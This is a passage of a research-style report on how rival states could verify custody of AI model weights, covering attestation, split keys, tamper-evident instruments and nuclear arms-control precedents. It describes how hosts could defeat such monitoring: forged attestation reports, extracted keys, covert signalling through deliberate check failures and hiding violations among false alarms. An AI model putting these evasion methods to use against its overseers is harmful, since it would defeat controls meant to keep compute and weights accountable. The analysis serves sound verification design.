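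The guarantee processor could be much simpler than an AI chip, and its design could be public without revealing the AI chip maker's trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the public design with microscope scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest running the same instructions on three guarantee processors from different manufacturers. If one result differed from the other two, the majority result would count, which would help if a rival distrusted the country where one of the processors was made.

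Encryption would be a large part of the work. In a rough estimate for an H100, which can do 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second, Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations per byte:

share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

| What the processor encrypts | Data per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to the CPU and wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |
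| Traffic to nearby AI chips | 900 GB | 3% |
| Traffic to the chip's own working memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |

Dedicated circuits would reduce the burden, and network cards already contain them. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is a promising place for the guarantee processor, because an operator can replace the card without replacing the AI chip. The card would have access to data moving between servers, but to less information about what happened inside each one.

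Building the processor into the AI chip would give it better access to the chip's data but take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in advanced AI work. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between about 2030 and 2034. The prototype described in the 2025 report measures power use, which reveals much less than direct access to a chip's data.

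### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025 researchers disclosed three attacks on trusted execution environments that require physical access to the server. KU Leuven and University of Birmingham researchers developed Battering RAM, and Georgia Tech and Purdue University researchers developed WireTap and TEE.fail. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on the newer type, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

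| Attack | Intel server processors affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 3rd-generation Xeon | Reading and altering protected memory |
| WireTap | 3rd-generation Xeon | Exposure of attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 | Extraction of attestation keys and forged reports |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that a hobbyist could assemble the equipment from secondhand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of attack at about $170,000. The team extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose official status was fully trusted and up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for software that had no protection.

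Nvidia's system relies on the CPU's trusted execution environment, so the attack also affected AI chips. Chuang and colleagues ran AI workloads without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added to stop earlier attacks. This was a serious breach of confidentiality, but the keys belonged to the program and were not AMD's attestation keys.

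A host with an Intel attestation key could give the verifier a report containing the registered hash while the server ran another model. An unprotected server could also obtain any decryption key that a custodian released in response to such a report.

### The makers' replies and the hardware of 2026

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms which processors the attack affects and repeats that such physical attacks are outside the scope of Intel's protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position, and AMD plans no fix. However, AMD did release updates in December 2025 for another flaw that required physical access, listed in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered that flaw out of scope too.

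The manufacturers' position makes sense for their main market. A cloud company guards its own buildings, and its customers mostly worry about hackers and dishonest administrators. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack physically. Chuang and colleagues object that many services use the technology to avoid trusting the operator.

In its response to the first two attacks, Intel said that an additional integrity mode on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors can protect against attacks like Battering RAM. TEE.fail is a different kind of attack. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, and Chuang's team expects such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* still described the remedy as a hardware change.

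The new systems of 2026 encrypt more links, but the servers attacked in 2025 also encrypted their memory, so encryption alone doesn't show that a system can resist such attacks. Chuang and colleagues tested Intel and AMD processors, so their results don't show whether Vera Rubin, which uses CPUs designed by Nvidia, has the same weakness. Intel (2026) similarly advertises "end-to-end protection" for AI workloads through an extension called TDX Connect. A rival would need to see independent specialists attack these systems with physical access to the hardware and no restrictions on opening it.

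### When the suspect owns the server

In custody verification, the host normally has physical control of the servers, a case that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. A signed report is therefore weak evidence when the host is a state, unless seals and surveillance are also used.

The host may be able to forge reports without touching the monitored cluster. Chuang and colleagues could use one extracted Intel key to sign false reports on any CPU. A host could take a key from a server in an unmonitored laboratory and use it to sign false reports for a machine whose seal is intact.

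The verifier can close this route by accepting signatures only from processors on a fixed list. Chuang and colleagues report that some services are already introducing such lists, along with checks that a server is in a secure cloud data center. Intel says owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. For a cloud service, the company that runs the data center can vouch for the machines. In custody verification, inspectors would list the processors during the first inventory and then seal the servers.

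But the host could have extracted a listed processor's key before the inspectors arrived, and the seal would still be intact and the signatures valid. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing new processors at random from factory stock and watching technicians install them. In a cluster of 12,500 eight-chip servers with two CPUs each, that would mean replacing 25,000 CPUs. If the AI chips' keys were also in doubt, replacing those chips would be far more expensive. Arranging for random selection and supervised installation before the cluster is built would be more practical.

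### Combining attestation with seals and cameras

Supporters can reply that physical monitoring covers attestation's main weakness, since a server in a guarded hall is hard to open unnoticed. Attestation, in turn, would reveal software changes that no camera could see. Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest supplementing signed workload records with tamper evidence, intelligence work and independent sensors. They consider the records quick to deploy but probably insecure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access.

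The argument for combining attestation with seals and cameras holds for detecting undeclared software. With seals and cameras alone, the host can change the software over the network without opening anything. With attestation alone, the host can open a server and extract the key. With both, the host has to defeat the physical monitoring or find a way to forge reports through software.

Suppose s is the chance that the host can open a server unnoticed, and v is the chance that it has a working software attack. If the two are independent, the chance that it has at least one way to cheat is:

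1 − (1 − s) × (1 − v)

If the host has a 10% chance of defeating each protection, it has a 19% chance of defeating at least one. That is much safer than leaving one route open, but the chance would be only 1% if the host had to defeat both. Improving the seals until the host has only a 1% chance of defeating them would still leave a 10.9% chance overall, because the software route would be no harder than before.

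Recent attacks show that v isn't zero. In 2026 researchers presented Fabricked, an attack that can forge attestation reports on AMD servers without physical access and worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. A perfect seal would reveal neither attack. The verifier would have to require prompt updates and exclude processors whose secrets might have leaked. It would also have to restrict the host's administrators, because an attacker who controls a server's basic software can do much more than an ordinary user.

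Security has improved in some products. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites iPhones, where publicly known methods of bypassing secure boot now work only on phones that haven't been updated for years. A state might still have unpublished methods, so the absence of a known attack is only limited reassurance.

Replaying customer answers in the closed room doesn't depend on the host's chips, so it could expose a forged report that hides the use of a different model. This check would miss work that sends no answers outside, though power meters might reveal such work if there were a lot of it.

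Neither replay nor power readings would help much against copying. A host could open one server, read out the weights, close it again and run the declared model exactly as before. Every later answer would match on replay, and every later attestation report could be genuine.

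## Locking the weights with keys that no one side holds

A verifier can use attestation reports to learn what machines run and to control which of them can read the weights. Sealed storage, which is unrelated to the physical seals on racks and cables, provides this control. The weights are encrypted on disk, and a key server releases the key only to a machine whose report matches an approved list.

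### How a machine gets the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by a security company and an AI developer, describes the exchange:

1. The server starts a small approved program, the loader, inside a trusted execution environment.
2. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys, and the chip includes the public one in its signed attestation report.
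3. The key server checks the signature and compares the reported software with the approved list.
4. If everything matches, it encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it.
5. The loader opens the message with its private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The host's network carries the message in step 4, but only the loader has the private key that decrypts it. If the host has altered the loader, the report won't match and the key server will refuse the request.

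A 32-byte key has about 10^77 possible values, so a billion computers that each tried a trillion values per second would need more than 10^48 years to try them all. The host can therefore keep encrypted backups in ten cities, and the verifier doesn't need to know where they are. The host has to show that nobody can open a copy without the verifier's agreement, rather than that no copy exists elsewhere, which is impossible to show.

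The key is much easier to smuggle out than a large file, and even the small leaks that the network gateway can't stop would carry it out within hours. So no person or ordinary computer can be allowed to have access to it in readable form.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief stores encrypted weights until there is a way to decrypt them. A host doesn't have to steal the file. It could also record the message in step 4, and a large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that most such exchanges have used. The two sides should choose newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, because they can't take back a message once it has been recorded.

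The approved list needs as much protection as the key. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, anyone who can edit the key server's rules can in practice decrypt the model, since they can approve a program of their own. If an approved loader turns out to have a flaw and stays on the list, an attacker can also start that version, receive the key and exploit the flaw. Both sides should therefore have to agree to every addition, and either should be able to suspend a faulty version. To check that the loader matches its published source code, the two sides can compile the code separately and compare the results.

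### Where the key can live

The joint paper considers three places to keep the key. A cloud company's key service is convenient, but the company could bypass its own rules, and an intruder who took over the owner's account could grant themselves access with a simple edit. A key server on the owner's machine avoids both risks but is hard to build securely. The key can also stay inside the trusted execution environment that generated it, an arrangement that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require.

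None of these is enough when the owner is the suspect. The cloud company or the owner would control the key in the first two cases, and in the third the key would be inside a processor in the host's building.

Banks and certificate authorities keep important keys in hardware security modules, small computers that generate a key internally, use it on request and have no command for exporting it in readable form. The US standard for these devices, FIPS 140-3, has four levels of protection. A level 3 module must erase its keys when someone opens its cover. A module at level 4, the highest, must detect someone breaking through the housing from any direction and resist attempts to disrupt it with abnormal voltages or temperatures.

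Commercial products for AI don't necessarily reach that level. Fortanix (2026), which sells a system for releasing keys to attested AI servers, lists certification at level 3 of the older FIPS 140-2. A rival state would want at least level 4, and would also want its own specialists to attack the module.

A module protects the key only until it sends the key to a server. It also has an owner, who can switch it off or refuse to connect it. A single module in either country would give that country's government too much control, so the next step is to divide the key.

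### Splitting a key among three holders

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Someone draws a straight line that starts at 7 and rises by a random amount at each step, say 5. Each holder receives the height of the line at one step. The arithmetic wraps around at 11, as a clock's does at 12, so 12 becomes 1:

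share = 7 + 5 × step, wrapped at 11

| Holder | Step | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 1 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 1 |
| Verifier | 2 | 7 + 10 = 17 | 6 |
| Third party | 3 | 7 + 15 = 22 | 0 |

Two points determine a line, so the host and the verifier can find it by combining their shares. The line rises from 1 to 6, or by 5 per step. Going back one step from the host's share gives 1 − 5 = −4, which wraps around to 7.

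One share reveals nothing about the key. The verifier knows that the line has height 6 at step 2, but for each possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one slope would produce that height. All eleven keys therefore remain equally likely, and no amount of computing can narrow them down. Real keys work the same way, with numbers of up to 78 digits. To require three holders instead of two, the method uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

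The choice of rule decides who can open the weights and who can block the others.

| Rule | Who can open the weights | Who can block | If the verifier's share is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host and verifier | The two together | Either one | Nobody can open them |
| All three | All three together | Any one | Nobody can open them |
| Any two of three | Any pair | Any pair | Host and third party can |
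| Host plus one other | Host with either of the others | The host, or the other two together | Host and third party can |

If each share independently had a 1% chance of being lost, the chance of the weights becoming unreadable would be about 2% if both the host's and the verifier's shares were needed, 3% if all three shares were needed, and 0.03% if any two of the three were enough.

But an "any two of three" rule also lets the verifier and the third party decrypt the host's model without the host, if they can get an encrypted copy. The host would then have to guard its encrypted backups closely, which removes much of the benefit.

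"Host plus one other" avoids this. A module creates two random numbers and combines them:

key = host's number XOR common number

The host keeps the first number, and the verifier and the third party each keep a copy of the second. Nobody can open the model without the host, which can make as many backups of its number as it likes. The verifier faces more risk, because the third party could side with the host, and the host now has two places from which to steal the second number.

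Under any of these rules, the shares have to be combined somewhere. If that happened in the host's office, the host would have the whole key. Each holder should therefore check the server's attestation report independently and send its share, encrypted, straight to the loader. The key also has to be generated where nobody can read it, for example inside a module that all three have inspected.

Some organizations already use parts of this arrangement. OutLayer, a blockchain service, documents a system in which a network of key-holders jointly supplies a master key to an attested machine, and no single holder ever assembles the key. Distrust publishes procedures for several people to decrypt data together on an isolated computer. Neither was built to withstand a state that owns the building where the machine sits.

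Chips in a large cluster fail every day, and a restarted server needs the key again, so officials in three capitals couldn't approve every request by hand. Each holder would need a module that answered requests automatically under agreed rules. The holders can't take the key back after releasing it, and it stays in the server's memory until the server restarts or its software erases it.

### Where the weights are readable

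AI chips have to work on unencrypted numbers. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for models of this size. The weights therefore exist in unencrypted form at several stages of their lifecycle.

| Stage | Where readable weights can exist | How to lock them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Chip memory across the cluster | Train inside trusted execution environments |
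| Checkpoints | Files saved during training | Encrypt them before they leave the protected hardware |
| Conversion to another format | The machine that rewrites the file | Use an attested program and register the new hash |
| Backups | Any copy made before encryption began | None, unless the verifier can find and erase it |
| Running the model | Chip memory in every server that runs it | Restrict access and protect the hardware physically |

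Published accounts disagree about whether Nvidia's B100 chip encrypts its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reported that it would, unlike its predecessor, the H100, but the researchers couldn't test this because no cloud company then offered the B100 with this feature. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that both generations keep the weights in the chip's memory as readable data, and that the hardware only controls which programs may read them. The chip needs the weights for every calculation, and encrypting them in memory would slow it too much.

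A verifier should assume the less favorable account is right. This memory sits in the same package as the chip, so an attacker can't simply plug a device in between the two, as researchers did with server memory in 2025. A state laboratory might still be able to read it, which is a reason to put the whole server in a tamper-responsive enclosure.

Training creates far more readable copies. The software commonly saves checkpoints that contain the weights and the running averages it needs to resume. A checkpoint can take about 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 TB for a model with a trillion parameters. A developer that saved one every hour for 90 days would write 2,160 checkpoints, and any one of the late ones would give the host nearly the finished model.

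Conversion is easier to overlook. Before putting a model into service, engineers often round its weights from two bytes each to one so that it needs fewer chips. The conversion program has to read the whole file and write a new one, so running it on an ordinary server leaves a readable copy there, even if the original and converted files are both encrypted.

Petrie and colleagues propose that AI chips encrypt weights before they leave the secure enclosure, so that only specified chips can decrypt them. *Tessera* (2026) describes a similar design for the smaller chips in phones and other devices. The developer encrypts a model's key so that only one device can decrypt it, and only for an approved program. The key never enters memory shared with other parts of the device.

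*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that trusted execution environments could in principle protect a model from the start of training onward, but that running a finished model in them is easier than training one. A large training run involves thousands of servers, and all the links between them also need protection.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest an alternative in which developers train on well-guarded ordinary servers, encrypt the finished weights, and immediately destroy the readable copies. This makes sense for an owner worried about theft, but it won't convince a rival that no readable copies remain, because inspectors can verify erasure only on the machines they know about.

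The value of a lock therefore depends on when it begins. If the host secretly kept the last checkpoint from before the lock, it could finish the training elsewhere:

cost of finishing = total training cost × share of training still to do

Suppose a training run costs $78 million, the estimate for GPT-4 given earlier. If the lock began halfway through, the host could finish training a hidden checkpoint for about $39 million. If it began at 90%, finishing would cost under $8 million, and after the last step it would cost nothing. This assumes that each training step costs about the same and that the host has chips available outside the monitored cluster. The lock therefore has to begin before training has produced anything worth keeping, ideally while the weights are still at their random starting values.

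### What companies built in 2025 and 2026

Companies have mostly developed this technology to protect model owners and customers from each other. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach a small trusted loader and never leave it in readable form. Most of the surrounding software can change often without affecting security, because it never handles readable weights. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code.

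Anthropic called this early research. Methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established, so it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security in the meantime. It was also exploring independent key servers run by other parties, the feature custody verification most needs.

Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes a similar design for running a company's private model on somebody else's computers. The key-release service gives the key only to an attested virtual machine. The operator can start and stop the service but can't read the model. Under a custody agreement, the company that owns the model would also have to be unable to read it, which this design doesn't require.

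In September 2026 the security company OPAQUE released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. It lets a developer specify the conditions under which a customer's machines may decrypt its model, and withdraw access later. OPAQUE reported that it had run the standard on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The public version's 91 tests, however, use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. Passing them shows that the program's logic works, but not that a particular server is secure.

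Other products mainly protect customers' data. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, encrypts requests so that neither it nor the cloud company can read them, and plans to publish the software that serves its models so auditors can examine it, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). The cloud company CoreWeave announced in October 2026 that customers could protect stored data with keys they control. It said it intended to add protection for data in use on Nvidia's Rubin chips. Fortanix instead advertises its product as a way for AI developers to put their models in customers' own data centers without exposing the models.

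The loss of speed seems acceptable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, cites a slowdown of less than 7% when running a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none when running one with 70 billion. These figures don't cover training.

The commercial work shows that attested key release is practical. It provides much less evidence that rivals could divide control of a key, because the model or data owner normally decides who gets it.

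### A rival's share as a veto

A government may regard its best model as a strategic asset, and the verifier's key share could let a rival disable it. In a crisis, the verifier could refuse every request, and servers that restarted could not load the model.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine a similar problem with AI chips that obey rules several states have to sign. If the signatures expire and every state has to renew them, one state can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. They are particularly concerned about a state that finds a way to free its own chips from these controls and then blocks the others. With split keys, the equivalent is a verifier that secretly keeps a readable copy of its own model and then locks the host out.

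Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing permission when the states can't all agree on a new one. This helps less with only three holders, because two would be a majority and could demand concessions from the third. Aarne and Petrie also mention an argument for keeping the veto, which is that powerful AI should advance only with the consent of every major state, though a government that believes it is ahead has little reason to accept that.

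The veto matters less if it covers only stored models. Aarne and Petrie suggest a comparable division, in which the veto applies to chips used for research but not to those that provide services. For custody, the split key could protect backups and unreleased models, while attested servers already running a model could pass its key to approved replacement servers. The service would then keep running even if the verifier used its veto. The verifier would give up little, since it aims to keep the weights on approved machines, not to switch them off. But if the whole cluster lost power, perhaps after an attack, the host would need the other key holders to restart the model, when a refusal could do the most harm.

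Time limits could also make a veto easier to accept. A share is a number, so it can't expire by itself. The holder's module could stop using it after a certain date, or the holders could replace all the shares while keeping the same key. In the example above, changing the slope from 5 to 3 gives new shares of 10, 2 and 5. The host's old share of 1 and the verifier's new share of 2 would produce the wrong key, 0. But the old shares can still be combined with each other to produce the right key, so the modules have to erase them.

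A time limit leaves open what happens when nobody renews. If the weights stay locked, the verifier can block access by doing nothing. If they open automatically, the host can gain access by stalling the talks until the deadline. One compromise is to let the third party decide after a delay. For example, opening the model might normally require all three holders, but after 30 days without agreement the host and the third party could open it without the verifier.

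An agreed emergency release could shorten the delay. The third party might release its share 72 hours after the host declared an emergency, with an immediate alarm to the verifier. The release should go to an attested loader if one is still available. If the host needs the key in readable form, the verifier would have to assume that the host has copied the weights, as it would after an unexplained gap in the camera record. The lock would no longer prevent copying, but the verifier would know when that protection had ended. Even 72 hours may be too long for a government that fears losing its model in the first hours of a war, but no arrangement of shares can give the host immediate access and keep the verifier's veto.

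Loss is easier to deal with. A spare key share held by a third party protects against a fire, a destroyed module or a government that collapses. In the worst case, a host that still had its data, code and chips could train the model again.

Splitting the key doesn't protect the weights if a server is compromised, and Aarne and Petrie point out that one compromised device may be enough to extract a model. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE acknowledges a related limit, which is that a valid signature can't show whether the signing key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it. Three holders who check the same forged report will all release their shares, so the servers still need physical protection.

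The host could also leave the locked model alone and train a second one in a hidden data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats finding hidden data centers as a separate task from checking declared ones, and Aarne and Petrie list stockpiling chips outside the scheme as one way to evade it. Cryptography can't prevent this, so the verifier has to rely on chip accounting and intelligence.

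## Choosing equipment that two rivals can both accept

Cameras, gateways and key modules all stand in the host's building and pass information to the verifier. The host may have tampered with an instrument, so the verifier needs to trust that its reports are accurate. The host also needs to trust that the instrument sends only what the two sides agreed, since the verifier may have built it to spy.

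In nuclear arms control, certification is the host's check that an instrument won't reveal secrets, and authentication is the verifier's check that its readings are genuine. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain that either check is fairly straightforward alone, but doing both is difficult because each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument in private. The host could use that opportunity to make the instrument overlook a violation, and the verifier could use it to add a hidden transmitter.

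Either side can veto a design, but the host appears to have the stronger position because it demands total confidence while the verifier accepts "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and colleagues point out that most arms agreements are reciprocal, so a host that abuses its position can expect the same treatment when the roles reverse.

### Why one trusted chip does not settle it

The simplest option would be a chip that both sides had inspected and accepted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how specialists could remove a chip's layers one at a time, scan each with an electron microscope and compare the scans with the published design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys it, so specialists can examine only a sample and not the chips that go into service.

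They might also miss something in the sample. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the change was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites work suggesting that close examination of selected areas may reveal such changes. A reader of the draft also thought that statistical tests of the chip's output would have exposed this attack. Neither reply gives much assurance against unpublished methods.

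*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available defenses from chip design through manufacturing, finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends combining several.

The chip's maker also answers to a government. A Chinese verifier would have reason to doubt an American chip even if it trusted the company, because the US government could order changes to it, and an American verifier would have the same doubt about a Chinese chip. If both sides put a flawed design in their AI chips, correcting it would be very expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data center chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

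### Instruments that answer yes or no

Warhead inspectors have worked on the same problem since the 1980s. Gamma rays from a closed container can show that it holds a nuclear warhead, but a detailed measurement would also reveal secrets of the design. Weapons laboratories therefore developed information barriers, which combine hardware, software and procedures to show inspectors a result but not the measurement behind it.

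Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, describes two instruments of this kind from Sandia National Laboratories. TRIS works as follows:

1. The instrument measures the gamma rays from a reference warhead and records them as a template.
2. It signs the template with a private key that it generates from two random numbers, one from each side, so that a later change to the template will show.
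3. On a later visit, it measures a container and compares the result with the template.
4. One processor handles the secret measurement. A second processor, separated by a metal plate, receives only unclassified messages and displays them on a handheld unit.

The inspectors can also check the instrument. They scan its case with eddy currents, which took about ten minutes on TRADS, the earlier model. To check the software, they enter a key they choose, and the instrument computes a hash that depends on both the key and the software. They compare this hash with one from an identical instrument whose software they know to be correct. The host can't prepare the hash in advance because it doesn't know which key the inspectors will choose.

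Yan and Glaser report in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that TRIS reliably identified various types of weapons and components in tests at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. An older system called CIVET, which Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed in 1988, also passed field trials on warheads.

Other instruments test an object against agreed thresholds instead of a template. A Russian system called AVNG checked whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether its composition was typical of weapons. The two sides have to fix the thresholds beforehand, because an inspector who could choose a new one each time would need only ten yes-or-no answers to narrow a mass between 0 and 8 kg down to within 8 grams.

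An AI verifier could use a similar barrier to check whether a stored file matches the registered hash. The hash would be easier to handle than a warhead template because it isn't secret. But both methods depend on the host providing a genuine reference. A template taken from a dummy warhead is worthless, as is the hash of an outdated model that the host has registered as its best.

The bigger difference is the workload. TRIS needed two small computers, modest even for their time, to measure one object during a visit. A gateway at a large AI site would have to process tens of gigabytes per second for years.

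### One device for use and another for dismantling

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way for both sides to have the last look. Host and verifier design the instrument together, and the host checks several identical copies. The verifier then picks one copy at random for use and at least one more to take home and dismantle. The two sides put any others under joint seal as spares, then test the chosen copy together and use it. The host has approved every copy, so it can accept whichever one the verifier picks. The verifier never examines the working copy in private, but the host couldn't know in advance which copies the verifier would dismantle.

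Suppose the host supplies ten copies, and the verifier uses one and dismantles three. A host that has altered some of the ten succeeds only if the verifier uses an altered copy and dismantles none of the other altered ones.

| Copies altered | Chance the host succeeds | Chance the verifier dismantles an altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% |

These are good odds for the verifier when it needs only one instrument, but a site with 100,000 chips might need 40 gateways. A host that wanted to send out a copy of the weights would need to alter only one of them. If the host supplied 50 gateways and the verifier dismantled ten, the chance of finding the altered one would be 20%. To raise the chance to 50%, the verifier would have to dismantle one gateway for every one it used. The calculation assumes that dismantling a gateway reveals the alteration, which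 the dopant attack puts in doubt.

Another option is for each side to supply part of the instrument. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, the host provides the hardware that handles the secret measurement and the inspectors provide its software. Each side also brings its own unit for displaying the result.

### Where the nuclear work stalled

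In August 2000, American specialists demonstrated an information barrier to Russian officials at Los Alamos, using six properties of plutonium. Russian scientists were meanwhile developing AVNG with American support under the Trilateral Initiative, a joint project with the IAEA. The initiative ended in 2002, before AVNG was finished. The scientists later completed it and, in June 2009, demonstrated it to a joint audience at Sarov, Russia, using several kilograms of plutonium.

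By then AVNG had lost its original purpose. The two countries had wanted such measurements for weapons plutonium stored at Mayak, in Russia, but Russia decided to store only plutonium it had converted into unclassified forms. Yan and Glaser report that most work on such systems has slowed since the late 1990s. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, permitted only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

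MacArthur and colleagues say that AVNG explored some of the issues in joint development but was not a true joint project. They say that the practical side of random selection is poorly understood and could become cumbersome and expensive. They knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host would let inspectors run on its site.

According to the working draft, three decades of research failed to produce mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely simple chips. The draft quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The laboratories did, however, build instruments that measured real warheads while keeping the readings hidden, and they demonstrated some of them to the other side. They had neither a treaty that required the instruments nor a full trial of each side's checks.

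China's Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry also completed its own information barrier in 2011, similar in function to the American system of 2000. Yan, who lists affiliations with both that institute and Princeton, wrote the review with a colleague based in America. Both of the countries most likely to need an AI agreement therefore have specialists who have worked on the problem.

### Separate devices that check one another

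Cankaya concludes in the working draft that researchers should stop trying to build complex chips that two rivals can both trust. In his design, each side uses a device from its own suppliers. The closed room for checking past traffic contains at least three computers, one trusted by the host, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and releases a result only if they agree.

Both sides still have to accept the parts that connect the devices, but these are simple optical components. An inspector can check a passive splitter under a microscope. If that isn't enough, technicians can replace it at short notice and send it to a laboratory.

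The verifier sends its questions into the room over a one-way link. The transmitter has a laser but no light detector, and the receiver has a detector but no laser, so the equipment in the room has no ordinary way to send anything back. The host also attaches splitters to the link to check for light travelling back out of the room.

Results need a separate way out, where the host's equipment converts each outgoing light signal into an electrical one and back again to remove anything hidden in the properties of the light. As at the gateway, the host also controls the timing, and a splitter lets the verifier check that nothing has changed on the way.

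Checking an AI model's work takes fast chips, which are too complex to secure. Cankaya proposes that each party's small trusted device pass the work to a fast untrusted one. The fast device computes its answer without seeing the one the host claimed, so a sabotaged chip can't fake a match when the small device compares the two. The small device could be very simple. In one related prototype, a device that checks another processor's results took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

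A host would have to corrupt both the verifier's and the third party's computers in the same way to get a false result approved. If it had a 10% chance of corrupting each, and the two chances were independent, it would have a 1% chance of success. If both computers contained the same flawed component, that chance could be close to 10%, so the verifier and the third party need to use different suppliers and share as little software as possible.

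A zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data, could eventually replace the computers in the closed room. The gateway would still have to record the traffic. According to the working draft, researchers took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips, or 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. A day without failures would give 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. Cankaya expects a model 100 times larger to need ten times as much computing for each proof. The proofs also can't yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips with a practical amount of computing, so he treats them as a backup plan.

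### When the devices disagree

Any one of the three computers can stop a result, so each extra computer adds false alarms. Suppose the room performs 10,000 checks a day and each computer makes a random error once in 30,000 checks. The three would then disagree about once a day even if nobody cheated.

In one such case, the verifier picks the hash of an answer that the cluster sent on Tuesday, and the host supplies the text. The host's computer and the third party's both report a match, but the verifier's reports a mismatch. The verifier's computer may have malfunctioned, or its designers may have made it fail on purpose. The host may also have corrupted the other two computers.

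The working draft calls for an investigation but leaves the procedure open. One workable sequence would be:

1. All three computers repeat the check on the same data. A passing fault, such as a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, will disappear.
2. If the disagreement persists, technicians give all three a harmless file whose hash everybody knows. A computer that gets this wrong is broken or badly designed.
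3. If all three pass, sealed spares of each type repeat the original check. If the verifier's spare sides with the other two computers, the original machine is at fault.
4. If the verifier's spare still disagrees, a fourth computer from another supplier performs the check in the same room.

A hash has only one correct value, so the two sides can always find out which computers were wrong, but finding out why is harder. The verifier would like to take a suspect machine apart at home, but the machine has handled the host's secrets, so the host won't let it leave. The two sides could cut its power to clear the memory and dismantle it together on site, and the verifier could take home a spare that has never handled secret data.

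The two sides also need a limit on faults to protect the host, because a machine could fail a check deliberately to send a message. Each failure can leak more than one bit if the verifier learns which check failed. A machine that chose one of 10,000 daily checks to fail could convey about 13 bits, so one failure a day would leak a 32-byte key in twenty days. Releasing only one combined result each day would reduce this to one bit a day.

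### Telling a fault from cheating

The most persistent objection in discussion of the draft concerns false alarms. Cankaya would use AI programs to judge whether recorded work broke rules on use, such as a ban on fraud. Two readers replied that these programs will flag a lot of innocent work. A host that wanted to cheat could keep its violations within the usual number of false alarms, and the verifier would learn to ignore the alarms. One of the two readers argued that this is more than a political problem, because the programs' error rate limits what any later investigation can establish.

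A simple example shows when the objection holds. Suppose honest work produces 100 alarms a month on average. Random variation is roughly the square root of that number, or 10, so a host that added ten violations a month would be hard to notice. Over a year, the host would add 120 alarms to an expected 1,200:

120 ÷ √1,200 ≈ 3.5

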